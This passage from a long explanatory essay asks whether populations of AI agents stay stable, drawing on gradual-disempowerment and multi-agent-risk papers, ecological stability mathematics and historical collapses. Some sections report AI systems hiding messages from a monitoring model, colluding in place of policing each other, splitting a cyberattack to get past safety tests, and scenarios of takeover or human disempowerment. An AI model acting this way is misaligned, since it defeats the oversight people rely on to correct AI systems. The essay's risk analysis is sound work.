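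Another commenter expected governments to intervene. The United States, its allies and China account for about two-fifths of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI industry, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was about to die, a handful of leaders could agree to slow down, much as they have avoided nuclear war. This is a serious objection to Critch's ending, but it doesn't support leaving the system to balance itself, because it relies on states taking control in time.

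### How people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

Critch's story ends in extinction and needs many things to go wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that needs no sudden jump in AI abilities and no plot by AI systems. It says that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society that could do without its members.

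People earn money by working and then spend it on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. If AI does the work, most of this income goes elsewhere, and production shifts to serve whoever receives it. People might still grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or state benefits, while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms.

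Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas, so an idea could spread even if its human followers did badly. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting.

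States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator relies on security forces whose members can refuse to shoot. An AI-run police force wouldn't refuse, and it might predict a protest and stop it before it began. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, which would weaken a government's reasons to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their people. This is only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work.

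The three systems may not correct one another, because influence between them can serve any purpose. A government can regulate an industry, but tobacco companies used their profits to shape both legislation and public attitudes for decades. Fixing a problem in one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. If citizens gain more direct power over the state, whoever can manipulate public opinion gains it too. Losing influence over one system therefore makes it harder to defend influence over the others, which creates a positive feedback loop.

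These are proposed mechanisms rather than measured effects. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that could reveal such a drift, such as AI's share of output and the complexity of new laws, and ask what thresholds might mark the point where people couldn't recover their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could fail, because impoverished consumers stop buying and angry voters may block data centres while their votes still count. Either would act as negative feedback, but it would have to act early, because both protections weaken as people become less necessary.

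### Could AI representatives protect their owners?

If everyone had a capable AI that faithfully served their interests, these AIs might foresee such traps and help people avoid them. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates as a partial remedy. One of them called this a good objection, but still expected races to the bottom to be hard to prevent because competition happens on so many levels. For example, your AI might negotiate an excellent contract with your employer, but your employer might then lose business to a fully automated rival. If your country bans full automation, it may fall behind a country that doesn't.

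A commenter on the paper defended the representatives more fully, arguing that good advice would be cheap, so people could keep roughly their initial share of influence even if they never coordinated. Fierce industrial competition might heat the Earth until the oceans boiled, but protecting people through that period would not cost much, especially if some agreed to live on as digital copies of their minds. States might gain power over individuals, but this would be a one-time shift, and people or their chosen successors would still run the states.

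The defence's author accepted that the result might be extremely unequal and that most of the natural world might be gone. People who own nothing have no share to preserve, and even owners may lose theirs, because wealth is hard to keep when its sources change. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison isn't decisive, because the aristocrats had no superhuman advisers, but it shows that owning wealth at the start is a weak guarantee of keeping it.

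### Why good members can make a bad group

The dispute over representatives raises a more general problem. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that highly capable agents could develop harmful behaviour when they interact, even if each one is aligned on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

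Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each followed its own rules correctly. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40.

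Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with different goals in which some agents could be made better off without making any worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can decide later. This serves its owner well, but if everyone's assistant did the same, the tables would run out. Aligning each agent better with its owner doesn't solve this, because the agents would still be acting on their owners' competing interests.

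Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as an agreement between sellers to keep prices high. It also threatens the mutual policing that David Brin hopes for, because an AI that should report another may help it instead. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 got messages through undetected 18% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 26% of the time. Nobody had trained the models for the task. All three models are old, but the trend is worrying because success rose with general ability.

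Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively. The driving experiment complicates the advice to keep AI systems diverse. Systems from different origins are less likely to share a flaw or to collude, but they are more likely to follow incompatible conventions.

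A group of AI systems can also do things that none of its members can do alone. Somebody planning a cyberattack could split it into harmless-looking steps and give each to a different system, every one of which had passed its safety tests. Small errors that are tolerable in one agent can multiply as others act on them. If harm results, a court may be unable to decide who is liable, because no single agent or owner caused it. Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, which can't reveal harms that arise only when several systems act together.

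Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, add that a real population will never consist only of well-behaved agents. They imagine 100 fishing boats receiving a radio order to turn back because there are whales in the area. Ninety boats obey, some out of concern for the whales and some for fear of a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a full catch, and Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

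The share of boats that obey warnings could fall even if no captain changed their behaviour. Suppose that 10 boats ignore warnings and 90 obey them, and that each boat that ignores warnings earns enough to add another like it every season, while the obedient boats only break even. After four seasons, 160 boats would ignore warnings and 90 would obey them. A population can therefore get worse without any member changing, because the worst-behaved members multiply fastest. A well-meaning majority can keep its share, as the strategy-stealing assumption says it can, only if it competes as effectively as the minority, and the captains who turn back have decided not to.

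Bariach and Law call such populations "unruly swarms", meaning that the agents' interactions produce behaviour nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. They compare AI agents' situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people live in constant strife because no common power restrains them. They still see value in aligning individual agents, since a population with more safe agents is probably safer, but they want people to invest just as seriously in the rules and incentives under which agents meet.

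The example depends on there being no penalty for disobedience. If a harbourmaster fined each offender more than the catch was worth, obedience would be more profitable and the same growth process would favour the obedient boats. Fish buyers could have a similar effect by refusing the offenders' catch, but each would be tempted to buy it at a low price. AI agents are also easier to stop than the comparison suggests, because they run on computers and accounts whose owners can usually shut them off. But the owners may not do so when the agent that ignores warnings is the one making money.

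### One dominant system or many rivals

A single superintelligent system that turned against people could take all their power at once, with nobody left to resist it. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer many rival systems, despite the risk of long wars between them.

The production web and gradual disempowerment challenge this preference. Both describe how people might lose all their power without any one party taking it, while the AI systems remain divided. In the 2021 discussion, Critch judged this the greater danger, putting the chance that competing cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by one system at no more than about 3%. These are one person's guesses. The commenter who expected governments to intervene agreed that a rebellion by systems from several companies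 or countries was a substantial possibility, but thought that reasonably good alignment with individual owners would remove most of the risk. Whether many systems are safer than one therefore depends on how often competition ends in drift as well as how often it ends in war.

The two dangers also call for different precautions. Safety with a single system depends almost entirely on whether its goals are good and whether anybody can still correct it. Good goals also help when there are many systems, but they may not be enough. Even if the first systems turn out well, the danger continues because new agents keep arriving, owners keep modifying them, and competition keeps rewarding those that cut corners.

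### Has competition ever been this destructive?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has raised two objections to such arguments. One is that harmful competition is nothing new, and no known case has come close to destroying humanity. Arms races, overfishing, price wars and industrial pollution did terrible damage in places, but people eventually negotiated, passed laws or ran out of money.

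Kulveit and colleagues answer that in every past case the competing states and companies still needed people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI removes that need, it removes this limit, and the historical record no longer applies. A selection effect also weakens the objection, as it does the argument from nature, because nobody could look back on a competition that had killed everyone. These answers explain why history may be a poor guide, but they are not evidence that the disaster will happen. The objection should still lower our confidence in the most extreme outcomes. It is much weaker against a loss of influence that leaves people alive, since that has happened to many groups.

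The other objection is that AI may also make coordination easier. Hammond and colleagues agree that AI systems could search for compromises people would miss, monitor agreements and mediate. But they warn that owners may adopt AI to gain an advantage over one another, and that systems able to solve human conflicts may have more complicated conflicts of their own, just as adults who can stop children from fighting still fight among themselves.

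Much then depends on which agreements become easier. Critch expected companies' AI systems to agree readily on simple aims, such as producing more, and to struggle to agree on aims that are hard to specify, such as protecting what people value. In that case, better bargaining would speed up the production web. Christiano doubted this too, and asked why American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would help each other make more of it. A company that gave its methods to a foreign rival would lose money and be driven out by competitors, like any other unprofitable firm.

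## What mathematical models say about large interacting systems

Critch and Christiano disagree about what competing AI companies would do, and no full population of such companies exists yet to observe. A mathematical model can show what follows if the members of a large system affect one another in a particular way, though it can't settle the disagreement. The best-known model of this kind comes from ecology. In 1972 Robert May found that complexity makes a system less stable when nothing has arranged its connections to work well together. Most ecologists at the time believed that rich, complex communities were more stable than simple ones.

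### May's limit

May's model starts from a system at rest, in which every part stays at a constant level. May had animal species in mind, but the parts could also be AI agents, and an agent's level could be the computing power it uses. Something then disturbs the levels slightly, and four numbers decide whether they return:

- S is the number of parts.
- C, the connectance, is the chance that one part directly affects another.
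- σ is the typical strength of such an effect, which is as likely to be harmful as helpful. If σ is 0.2 and one agent rises 1 unit above its resting level, an agent that it affects typically begins to rise or fall by 0.2 units per unit of time.
- d is self-damping, the rate at which a part with no connections would return to rest.

In a system of S parts, where any part affects another with probability C, each part is affected by about S × C others. Some push it up and some push it down, so their effects partly cancel. A person who takes 100 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, because 10 is the square root of 100. So if each effect has a typical strength of σ, the combined push on each part is about σ√(SC). Damping pulls the part back towards rest with strength d. If the push is stronger than the pull, some disturbances grow and the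 system moves away from rest. A large random system is therefore almost certainly stable if σ√(SC) is less than d, and almost certainly unstable if it is greater.

The exact argument separates a disturbance into patterns that each grow or shrink at their own rate. Mathematicians call these rates eigenvalues and plot them as points on a plane. A pattern shrinks if its point is left of zero and grows if it is right of zero, and the point's height shows how fast the pattern oscillates. *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities* plots the eigenvalues of a random matrix with 500 rows and columns, and they fill an almost perfect circle. The circle's radius is σ√(SC), and damping shifts the circle left by d. The system is stable if the whole circle stays left of zero, which requires the radius to be smaller than d.

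If d = 1, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, a system of 100 parts is stable, because σ√(SC) is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, which is less than d. A system of 400 parts is unstable, because σ√(SC) is 0.2 × √40, or 1.26. σ√(SC) equals d when 0.1 × S is 25, so the limit is 250 parts. The larger system is unstable because it has more connections, though its individual parts are no worse and its typical connection is no stronger.

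With these numbers, the system reaches the limit of stability when each part is affected by 25 others, however many parts there are. So a million agents could be stable if each dealt with 20 others, while 300 could be unstable if each dealt with 30. Halving the strength of the effects would quadruple the number of partners each agent could have. Anyone who wants to stabilise such a system can therefore cut connections, weaken them or increase the damping. For AI agents, this might mean barring some from trading with one another, capping the size of transactions, or slowing an agent down when its activity departs from normal. A regulator could impose these limits, but careful owners might adopt some of them voluntarily.

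May used the random system as a baseline, not as a prediction that rainforests should collapse, and *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describe May's paper as partly a polemic. Since large ecosystems do persist, they must differ from random systems in some way, and May urged ecologists to look for "the devious strategies of nature" that keep them stable. Anyone who expects a large population of AI agents to balance itself faces the same challenge of explaining what about the agents' connections would keep it stable, since large numbers alone aren't enough.

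The result covers only small disturbances around a resting point, and a fast-changing AI economy might never be at rest. It also depends on how one draws the random numbers, and *The stability of large random matrices and their products* contains counterexamples to May's original claim. Crossing the stability limit does not necessarily mean collapse, either. *A minimal generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026), a study of communities of microbes, finds that populations can stay steady, fluctuate chaotically with some dying out, or grow without bound, depending on the model's parameters. In a market, the chaotic case might look like endless volatility with frequent bankruptcies.

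### Why mutual benefit can destabilise

In May's random system, the effect of one part on another is unrelated to the effect in the other direction. In real relationships, the two are usually related. Foxes gain from rabbits and rabbits lose from foxes, while bees and flowers both gain from each other. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how May's limit changes when such pairs make up the whole system.

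Whether parts help or harm each other affects a system's stability. If two parts each have damping of 1 and help each other with a strength of 0.9, a disturbance that raises both shrinks at a rate of only 0.1 (1 − 0.9). At a strength of 1.1, it grows. If one part helps the other with a strength of 1.1 and the other harms it equally, their levels oscillate, but the disturbance still shrinks at a rate of 1. This is because a rise in either part changes the other in a way that pushes the first back down, which is negative feedback.

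In a large system of such predator-prey pairs, the eigenvalues form a tall, narrow ellipse instead of a circle. If interaction strengths follow a bell curve, the ellipse's half-width is 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the circle's radius, so the system can be much more complex before the ellipse reaches zero. When the paired effects have the same sign, with half the pairs mutually helpful and half mutually harmful, the ellipse is wide and flat and reaches zero at a much lower level of complexity.

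If every link is mutually beneficial, the effects no longer cancel. The total benefit to each part then grows in proportion to its number of partners instead of the square root of that number. With σ = 0.2, the average benefit from one partner is 0.2 × √(2/π), or about 0.16. With 63 parts and C = 0.1, each part has about 6.2 partners and receives a total benefit of 0.99, just below the damping of 1. Adding a 64th part raises the total to 1.01, above the damping. The table shows the limits that Allesina and Tang's formulas give for the same values as before.

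| Kind of link | Possible example among AI agents | Largest stable system |
|---|---|---|
| One side gains, the other loses | An auditor earns a bounty for each fraud it exposes | 1,893 |
| Random | No pattern in who helps or harms whom | 250 |
| Both sides lose | Two sellers fight over the same customers | 99 |
| Half both gain, half both lose | A market with alliances and feuds | 93 |
| Both sides gain | Two manufacturers supply each other | 63 |

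David Brin's proposal to reward AI systems for exposing one another would create the most stable kind of link in the table, if the rewards worked as intended. More fraud would support more auditors, who would reduce the fraud and therefore their own rewards. Ordinary rivalry lowers the limit, because two sellers that harm each other form a positive feedback loop. People who expect competition to keep AI systems in check may be thinking of auditors, when most of the competition in a market is between sellers.

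Mutual benefit comes last, although the argument from nature treats it as reassuring. "Unstable" here means only that a disturbance grows, whether up or down. Companies that buy from one another can boom together, but the same loop can make them shrink together. *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse* (Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2019) describes this in plants and the insects that pollinate them. Insects that visit the same plants help one another by keeping the plants alive, which lets the community withstand harsher conditions than it otherwise could. But if conditions keep getting worse, all the insect populations may collapse at once, because each depends on the others.

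A system can benefit even if only some of its parts are auditors. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of this research, gives a more general version of the rule, that a system is stable if σ√(SC) × (1 + ρ) is less than d. ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair, and is negative if they tend to have opposite signs. The unstable system of 400 parts would become stable if 1.26 × (1 + ρ) were less than 1, which requires a correlation below about −0.21. A system with only predator-prey links has a correlation of −0.64.

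Stability also depends on how the links are arranged. Allesina and Tang simulated predator-prey systems with C = 0.1 and damping four times the typical strength of an effect. With links placed at random, systems of up to 1,201 species were stable at least half the time. When the links were arranged as in two common models of real food webs, that limit fell to 1,134 species in one model and 461 in the other. In systems where species benefit each other, it fell from 41 to 28 when specialists interacted only with partners that generalists also interacted with. Many specialised AI agents that all rely on the same few general-purpose models would be linked in a similar way.

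However, Allesina and Tang's predator-prey systems can be stable at any size if the gain to one member of each pair nearly equals the loss to the other. Many weak links make such a system less stable, because they make it more like a random one. By this reasoning, an auditor adds a lot of stability if its income and its effect on fraud are both large, but little if it catches only an occasional fraud.

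To apply these models to AI agents, somebody would have to measure how one agent's activity responds to another's. A platform that hosts many agents could briefly slow a random selection of them and record what the others do. The sign and size of the responses would give estimates of C, σ and ρ, and how quickly the slowed agents recovered would help to estimate d. Until somebody makes these measurements, we can use the theory to identify which facts matter, but not to determine which side of the limit we are on.

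### Agents that learn

Species in these models respond to one another in fixed ways, but AI agents can change their strategies. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) drew the payoffs of a game at random, kept them fixed, and let each player learn by gradually shifting towards the actions that had worked well. In some games the players settled on steady strategies. In others their strategies cycled, or changed chaotically without ever repeating.

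Sanders and colleagues then calculated that, in games with very many possible actions, the range of conditions under which players settle shrinks towards nothing as the number of players increases. They suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. This resembles May's result and arises for a similar reason. Each player is trying to adapt to others who are also changing, so with more players, each has more changes to keep up with.

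*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) points out that every agent in that model plays against all the others. Real agents mostly deal with only some of the others. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) studies players on a network who use Q-learning, a common method in which each agent keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays. It proves that the players always reach a single equilibrium if they explore enough, meaning that they often try actions other than the one that currently looks best.

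Exploration dampens instability, because a player who often acts at random reacts less to what the others do. But players who choose entirely at random achieve very little, even though they are predictable as a group. Owners who want their agents to win will have them exploit what they have learned, so competition may push exploration below the level that keeps the whole population steady. If so, agents would explore enough only where somebody enforced a minimum. Researchers could test this by letting the same trading agents learn together in groups of increasing size, with and without a required minimum of exploration, and checking at what size their strategies stop settling.

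### A tipping point, worked through

May's limit concerns small disturbances around one resting point. The lake described earlier has two, one clear and one murky, and a simple equation shows how gradual change can move it from one to the other:

dx/dt = a − bx + x^p/(x^p + 1)

Here x is the amount of nutrient in the water, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. Nutrient flows in from the surrounding land at rate a, and the lake loses it at rate bx, which increases with x. The last term is the rate at which the lake bed releases nutrient back into the water. It is close to zero in a clear lake, rises steeply around x = 1, and then levels off at 1. The number p sets how steeply it rises. This release is the positive feedback, because more nutrient in the water makes the bed release more.

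Let b = 1 and p = 8, and let the inflow a be 0.5. The lake is at rest when inflow and release together equal the loss, which happens at three points:

- At x = 0.504 the bed releases 0.004. Together with the inflow of 0.5, this matches the loss of 0.504. The lake is clear.
- At x = 1 the bed releases exactly half its maximum, 0.5, and the total of 1 matches the loss of 1.
- At x = 1.452 the bed releases 0.952, and the total again matches the loss. The lake is murky.

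The middle balance point, x = 1, is unstable. At x = 1.1 the bed releases 0.68, so the lake gains 1.18, loses 1.1 and grows richer until it reaches 1.452. At x = 0.9 the bed releases only 0.30, so the lake gains 0.80, loses 0.9 and clears until it reaches 0.504. The clear lake therefore recovers from a storm that washes in 0.4 units of nutrient, but 0.6 units would push it past the threshold at x = 1 and turn it murky for good.

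If the inflow rises slowly, perhaps because nearby farms use more fertiliser, the clear state gets only a little worse, but the ridge moves towards it.

| Inflow a | Clear state | Ridge | Largest push the clear lake survives | Rate of return after a small push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

When the inflow a reaches about 0.66, the clear state and the ridge meet at x = 0.77 and disappear. At that point, a small rise in the lake's nutrient level increases the release from the lake bed by as much as it increases the lake's losses, so nothing pulls the level back down. With any more inflow, nutrient builds up until x reaches about 1.64.

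Returning the inflow to 0.65 doesn't help, because the murky state still exists there. It disappears only when the inflow falls to about 0.39, where the murky state meets the ridge at x = 1.20. The lake then clears, and x falls to about 0.39. To undo the collapse, people have to cut the inflow by about 41% from the level that caused it. Because of this effect, called hysteresis, preventing a collapse can be much easier than reversing it.

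Slower recovery from small disturbances may give some warning that a system is close to tipping. The last column of the table shows that the lake's return after a small push becomes nearly three times slower as the inflow rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Lever and colleagues found that in their model of plants and pollinators, the direction in which recovery is slowest also indicates which species will gain or lose when the community tips. They expect this to work less well where delayed negative feedback causes oscillations, which might be common in a population of AI agents.

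A similar loop could arise with AI if companies hand a task to agents, fewer people learn to do it, and the shortage of skilled people makes companies hand over more. But in the lake equation, if p is 2 instead of 8, the bed's release never rises faster than the lake's loss, so each inflow has only one resting point. The lake then worsens gradually and recovers along the same path. Anyone who predicts a sudden, hard-to-reverse loss of human skills therefore has to show that the feedback is steep as well as positive. Records of how many people can still do a task as its automation spreads, and of how fast skills return when companies reverse course, would help test this. Even for lakes, the field evidence is more contested than the equation suggests.

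### Three models from 2026

Three recent papers apply similar mathematics to AI systems or to the institutions that govern them. Their models were not fitted to data, so each result is only as reliable as its assumptions.

**Populations of agents.** *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) uses ideas from the theory of economic growth to describe a system that creates and retires its own AI agents. The agents belong to families with different jobs, such as perception and reasoning. A central orchestrator divides computing power and memory among them. A family grows if one more agent in it would add net value, and shrinks otherwise.

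The outcome depends on spillovers, meaning how much each family of agents raises or lowers the output of the others, and on returns to scale, meaning whether each extra agent adds more or less than the one before. According to Garnier, weak spillovers and falling returns lead to a single stable mix of families. With stronger spillovers, several mixes are possible, and the starting population determines which one emerges. With rising returns, the populations can cycle endlessly, and if spillovers are also strong, they can grow until the orchestrator imposes a cap. In one example of how the starting population matters, three families that start with 5 agents each end near 6.1, 5.8 and 1.4, while the same families starting with 2, 3 and 6 end near 2.3, 4.9 and 5.2.

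But the example doesn't follow from the equations. Garnier measures welfare by the logarithm of each family's output, so a 1% rise in output adds the same welfare at any level of output. Spillovers in the model raise or lower output by a percentage, so they don't change the value of an extra agent and drop out of the growth rule. Each family then has only one resting size, which equals its weight in total welfare times its returns to scale, divided by the cost of an agent. In Garnier's baseline case, the first family would settle at 0.35 × 0.7 / 1, or about 0.25, but Garnier reports 4.2. Counting the benefit to other families changes the resting size slightly, but each family still has only one.

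Garnier also proves that if families grow according to their true contribution to total welfare, welfare keeps rising until the population comes to rest. The population therefore cannot cycle, because a cycle would return it to an earlier, lower level of welfare. There could be several equilibria with a different measure of welfare, and there could be cycles with a growth rule that ignores effects on other families, but the equations used in the examples lead only to the single stable mix.

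Garnier's agents also have no interests of their own and obey a central planner, as Garnier acknowledges, so the model would be a poor guide to a world of rival owners even if its results held. It could still be useful to a company that runs thousands of agents, and such a company could test it. The company could randomly vary the number of agents in one family to measure the spillovers and returns to scale directly. It could also start otherwise identical systems with different mixes of agents and see whether they end up alike.

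**People and AI under governance.** *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats people and AI as partners who can benefit each other, but only under rules. Its simulations track people's average well-being, AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict. An index of coexistence is high when the first three are high and conflict is low.

Under moderate governance, the index reaches 0.991, and the system recovers from shocks to trust, physical conditions or governance in 4.0 to 7.4 units of time. Without governance, it also recovers quickly, but to a poor state, with an index of about 0.32 and six times as much conflict. Heavy governance prevents AI from dominating but also holds back AI development, and the index is only 0.352. The system then recovers quickly from shocks to trust and physical conditions but takes 85.0 units of time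 to recover from a shock to governance.

Chakraborty assumes that governance stabilises the system. In the equations, governance and the penalty for conflict both add to the damping, as a larger d does in May's model, while mutual benefit subtracts from it. Chakraborty proves that if the damping outweighs the mutual benefit, the system has one equilibrium and always reaches it. More governance or a stronger penalty therefore makes stability easier to prove, whatever effect real regulators have.

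The simulated system doesn't meet that condition, because where it ends up depends on where it starts. Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7.0% to a state in which neither side benefits much. How advanced AI was at the start mattered more than how strong governance was. This may be the result that most deserves attention, because it suggests that moderate governance can come too late. But the boundary between these outcomes and the 85.0 units both depend on values that Chakraborty chose rather than measured. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model, not as measurements of real societies.

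Researchers could test the prediction about heavy governance by comparing hospitals or schools that use similar AI systems under light, moderate and strict oversight. They would need to agree beforehand on how to measure benefit and conflict, then record how long each place takes to recover from an outage, a scandal or the sudden loss of its oversight staff. The model predicts that the places with the strictest oversight will do well after an outage or a scandal but badly after suddenly losing their oversight staff.

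Active control also has to withstand the controversies it causes. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how controversies affect public trust in AI used by government. In the model, each person's trust moves towards that of the people around them and towards their own initial view, and it falls when controversies arise. Each controversy lingers in memory and sets off others.

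Whether the system recovers depends mainly on γ, the share of past controversy that people remember from one step to the next, and β, the amount of new controversy that each controversy creates. The effects of a scandal fade if γ + β is less than about 1. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each step leaves about 90% of the disturbance, and half of it is gone after about seven steps. With the same γ, the disturbance takes about 34 steps to halve if β is 0.48. If β is 0.52, it grows and doubles about every 35 steps.

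The level of trust doesn't appear in this condition. Lai and colleagues conclude that low public trust can be stable, returning to its low level after each scandal, and that high trust can be fragile. They also stress that a recovery of trust doesn't show that the institution deserves it. People may have stopped complaining about a harm that nobody put right.

This conclusion follows from the model being linear, so that a disturbance twice as large always has exactly twice the effect. In any linear model, the resting level does not affect how quickly the system returns to it. A real public might behave differently if people who had lost most of their trust stopped listening to corrections. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out tipping points and hysteresis, so a stable system in the model always recovers from a single scandal, however large. They also assume that higher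 trust leads to more controversy, because trusted systems attract more attention. If distrust led to more controversy instead, the two would reinforce each other, and the system would become unstable at lower values of γ and β.

This model would be the easiest of the three to check, because survey organisations already track trust in institutions and newspapers record scandals. Researchers could estimate γ and β from these data for several countries and see whether the estimates predict how long each country takes to recover. They could also compare countries with similar γ and β but different levels of trust. The linear model implies that scandals should fade equally fast in these countries, so a clear difference would count against it.

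## Ecosystems that changed abruptly, and how strong the evidence is

The equation for a lake with two stable states shows that gradual change can cause a sudden collapse, but it doesn't show how often this happens in nature. Ecologists have spent decades looking for such collapses. Four of the best-known cases are a Dutch lake, the coral reefs of Jamaica, the cod off Newfoundland and the fish of Lake Victoria. The causes differ, and only the Dutch lake closely matches the equation.

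### A lake that lost its plants

Until the late 1960s, Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands had clear water and plenty of underwater plants. Phosphorus, a nutrient that reaches lakes in sewage and fertiliser, slowly built up in the water. When it rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, the plants disappeared and blooms of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) turned the water murky. The usual explanation is that the rise in phosphorus was enough to cause this change without a storm or other sudden trigger.

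Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes how murky water keeps itself murky. Too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and feeding fish stir up the bare mud, which blocks more light. Zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, also have nowhere to hide from fish, so the algae multiply. In a clear lake, plants keep the water clear by holding the mud down, taking up nutrients and sheltering the zooplankton.

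Phosphorus in Lake Veluwe began to fall in 1979, after the authorities acted to reduce it, but the water didn't clear until about 1996. *Resilience of alternative stable states during the recovery of shallow lakes* (2007) reports that the plants returned only when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had disappeared. It also identifies three stable states in 30 years of records, one more than the simple equation allows.

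### Reefs that seaweed took over

*Catastrophes, Phase Shifts, and Large-Scale Degradation of a Caribbean Coral Reef* (Hughes, 1994) describes Jamaican reefs where living coral covered more than half of the surface in the late 1970s. By the early 1990s, coral covered less than 5% and seaweed covered more than 90%. Hughes attributed the change to overfishing, hurricanes and disease.

The slow variable was the loss of seaweed-eating fish. Fishing had removed most of them, but the sea urchin *Diadema antillarum* still grazed the reefs and kept the seaweed down. A hurricane broke up much of the coral in 1980. In 1983 and 1984, a disease killed nearly all of these urchins across the Caribbean, and no other grazer was common enough to replace them.

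Mumby (2009) describes a feedback that could keep the seaweed in place. Seaweed makes it harder for young corals to establish themselves, so fewer corals replace those that die. As the coral shrinks, the same number of grazers has a larger area to crop, so they graze each patch less often and the seaweed spreads further. But Mumby says nobody has proved that reefs have two stable states. Where the urchins recovered in parts of Jamaica, seaweed declined and more young corals settled, so a reef may simply move back and forth as grazing changes.

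Reefs across the wider region did not all change in the same way. *The timing and causality of ecological shifts on Caribbean reefs* classifies 49 shifts: in 30, coral declined while seaweed increased; in 15, seaweed increased without any loss of coral; and in 4, coral declined without any increase in seaweed. More shifts followed regional coral deaths than chance would explain, so seaweed may often occupy space that dead coral has already left. The reefs also lay along a continuum of coral and seaweed cover, which suggests that some could recover if people removed the source of the damage. For Jamaica, the list of causes may be incomplete, because the monitoring appears to have left out at least one potentially important factor, according to *Coral-reef catastrophe*, by Hodgson, Ogden and Hughes.

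### Cod that were slow to come back

Cod off Newfoundland and Labrador supported one of the world's largest fisheries for centuries. Factory trawlers arrived from Europe in the 1950s and 1960s, and the yearly catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and set quotas. But government scientists overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s, partly because they relied on how much cod the trawlers caught per hour. Crews could still find the last dense shoals, so their hourly catch stayed high while the stock shrank. By 1992, the stock had fallen by well over 90%. Canada closed the fishery that year, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

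The slow variable was the number of older, larger cod, which produce most of the eggs. Unusually cold water around 1990 and a collapse of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, may have been the trigger. Researchers disagree about how much either mattered compared with fishing.

Researchers also disagree about what kept the cod scarce. One proposal is that adult cod normally eat the small fish that prey on cod eggs and compete with young cod. When the adults are gone, the small fish multiply and fewer young cod survive. This explanation fits Newfoundland poorly, because capelin, the most important small fish there, also became scarce. Other possible causes are seals, a lack of food and the limited fishing that continued. Canada ended the ban in 2024, after 32 years, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch.

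Unlike the reefs, the cod had a manager who surveyed them every year and could set catch limits. This was monitoring with correction, one of the middle forms of active control, and it failed to save the cod because the measurements were wrong.

### A lake that gained a predator

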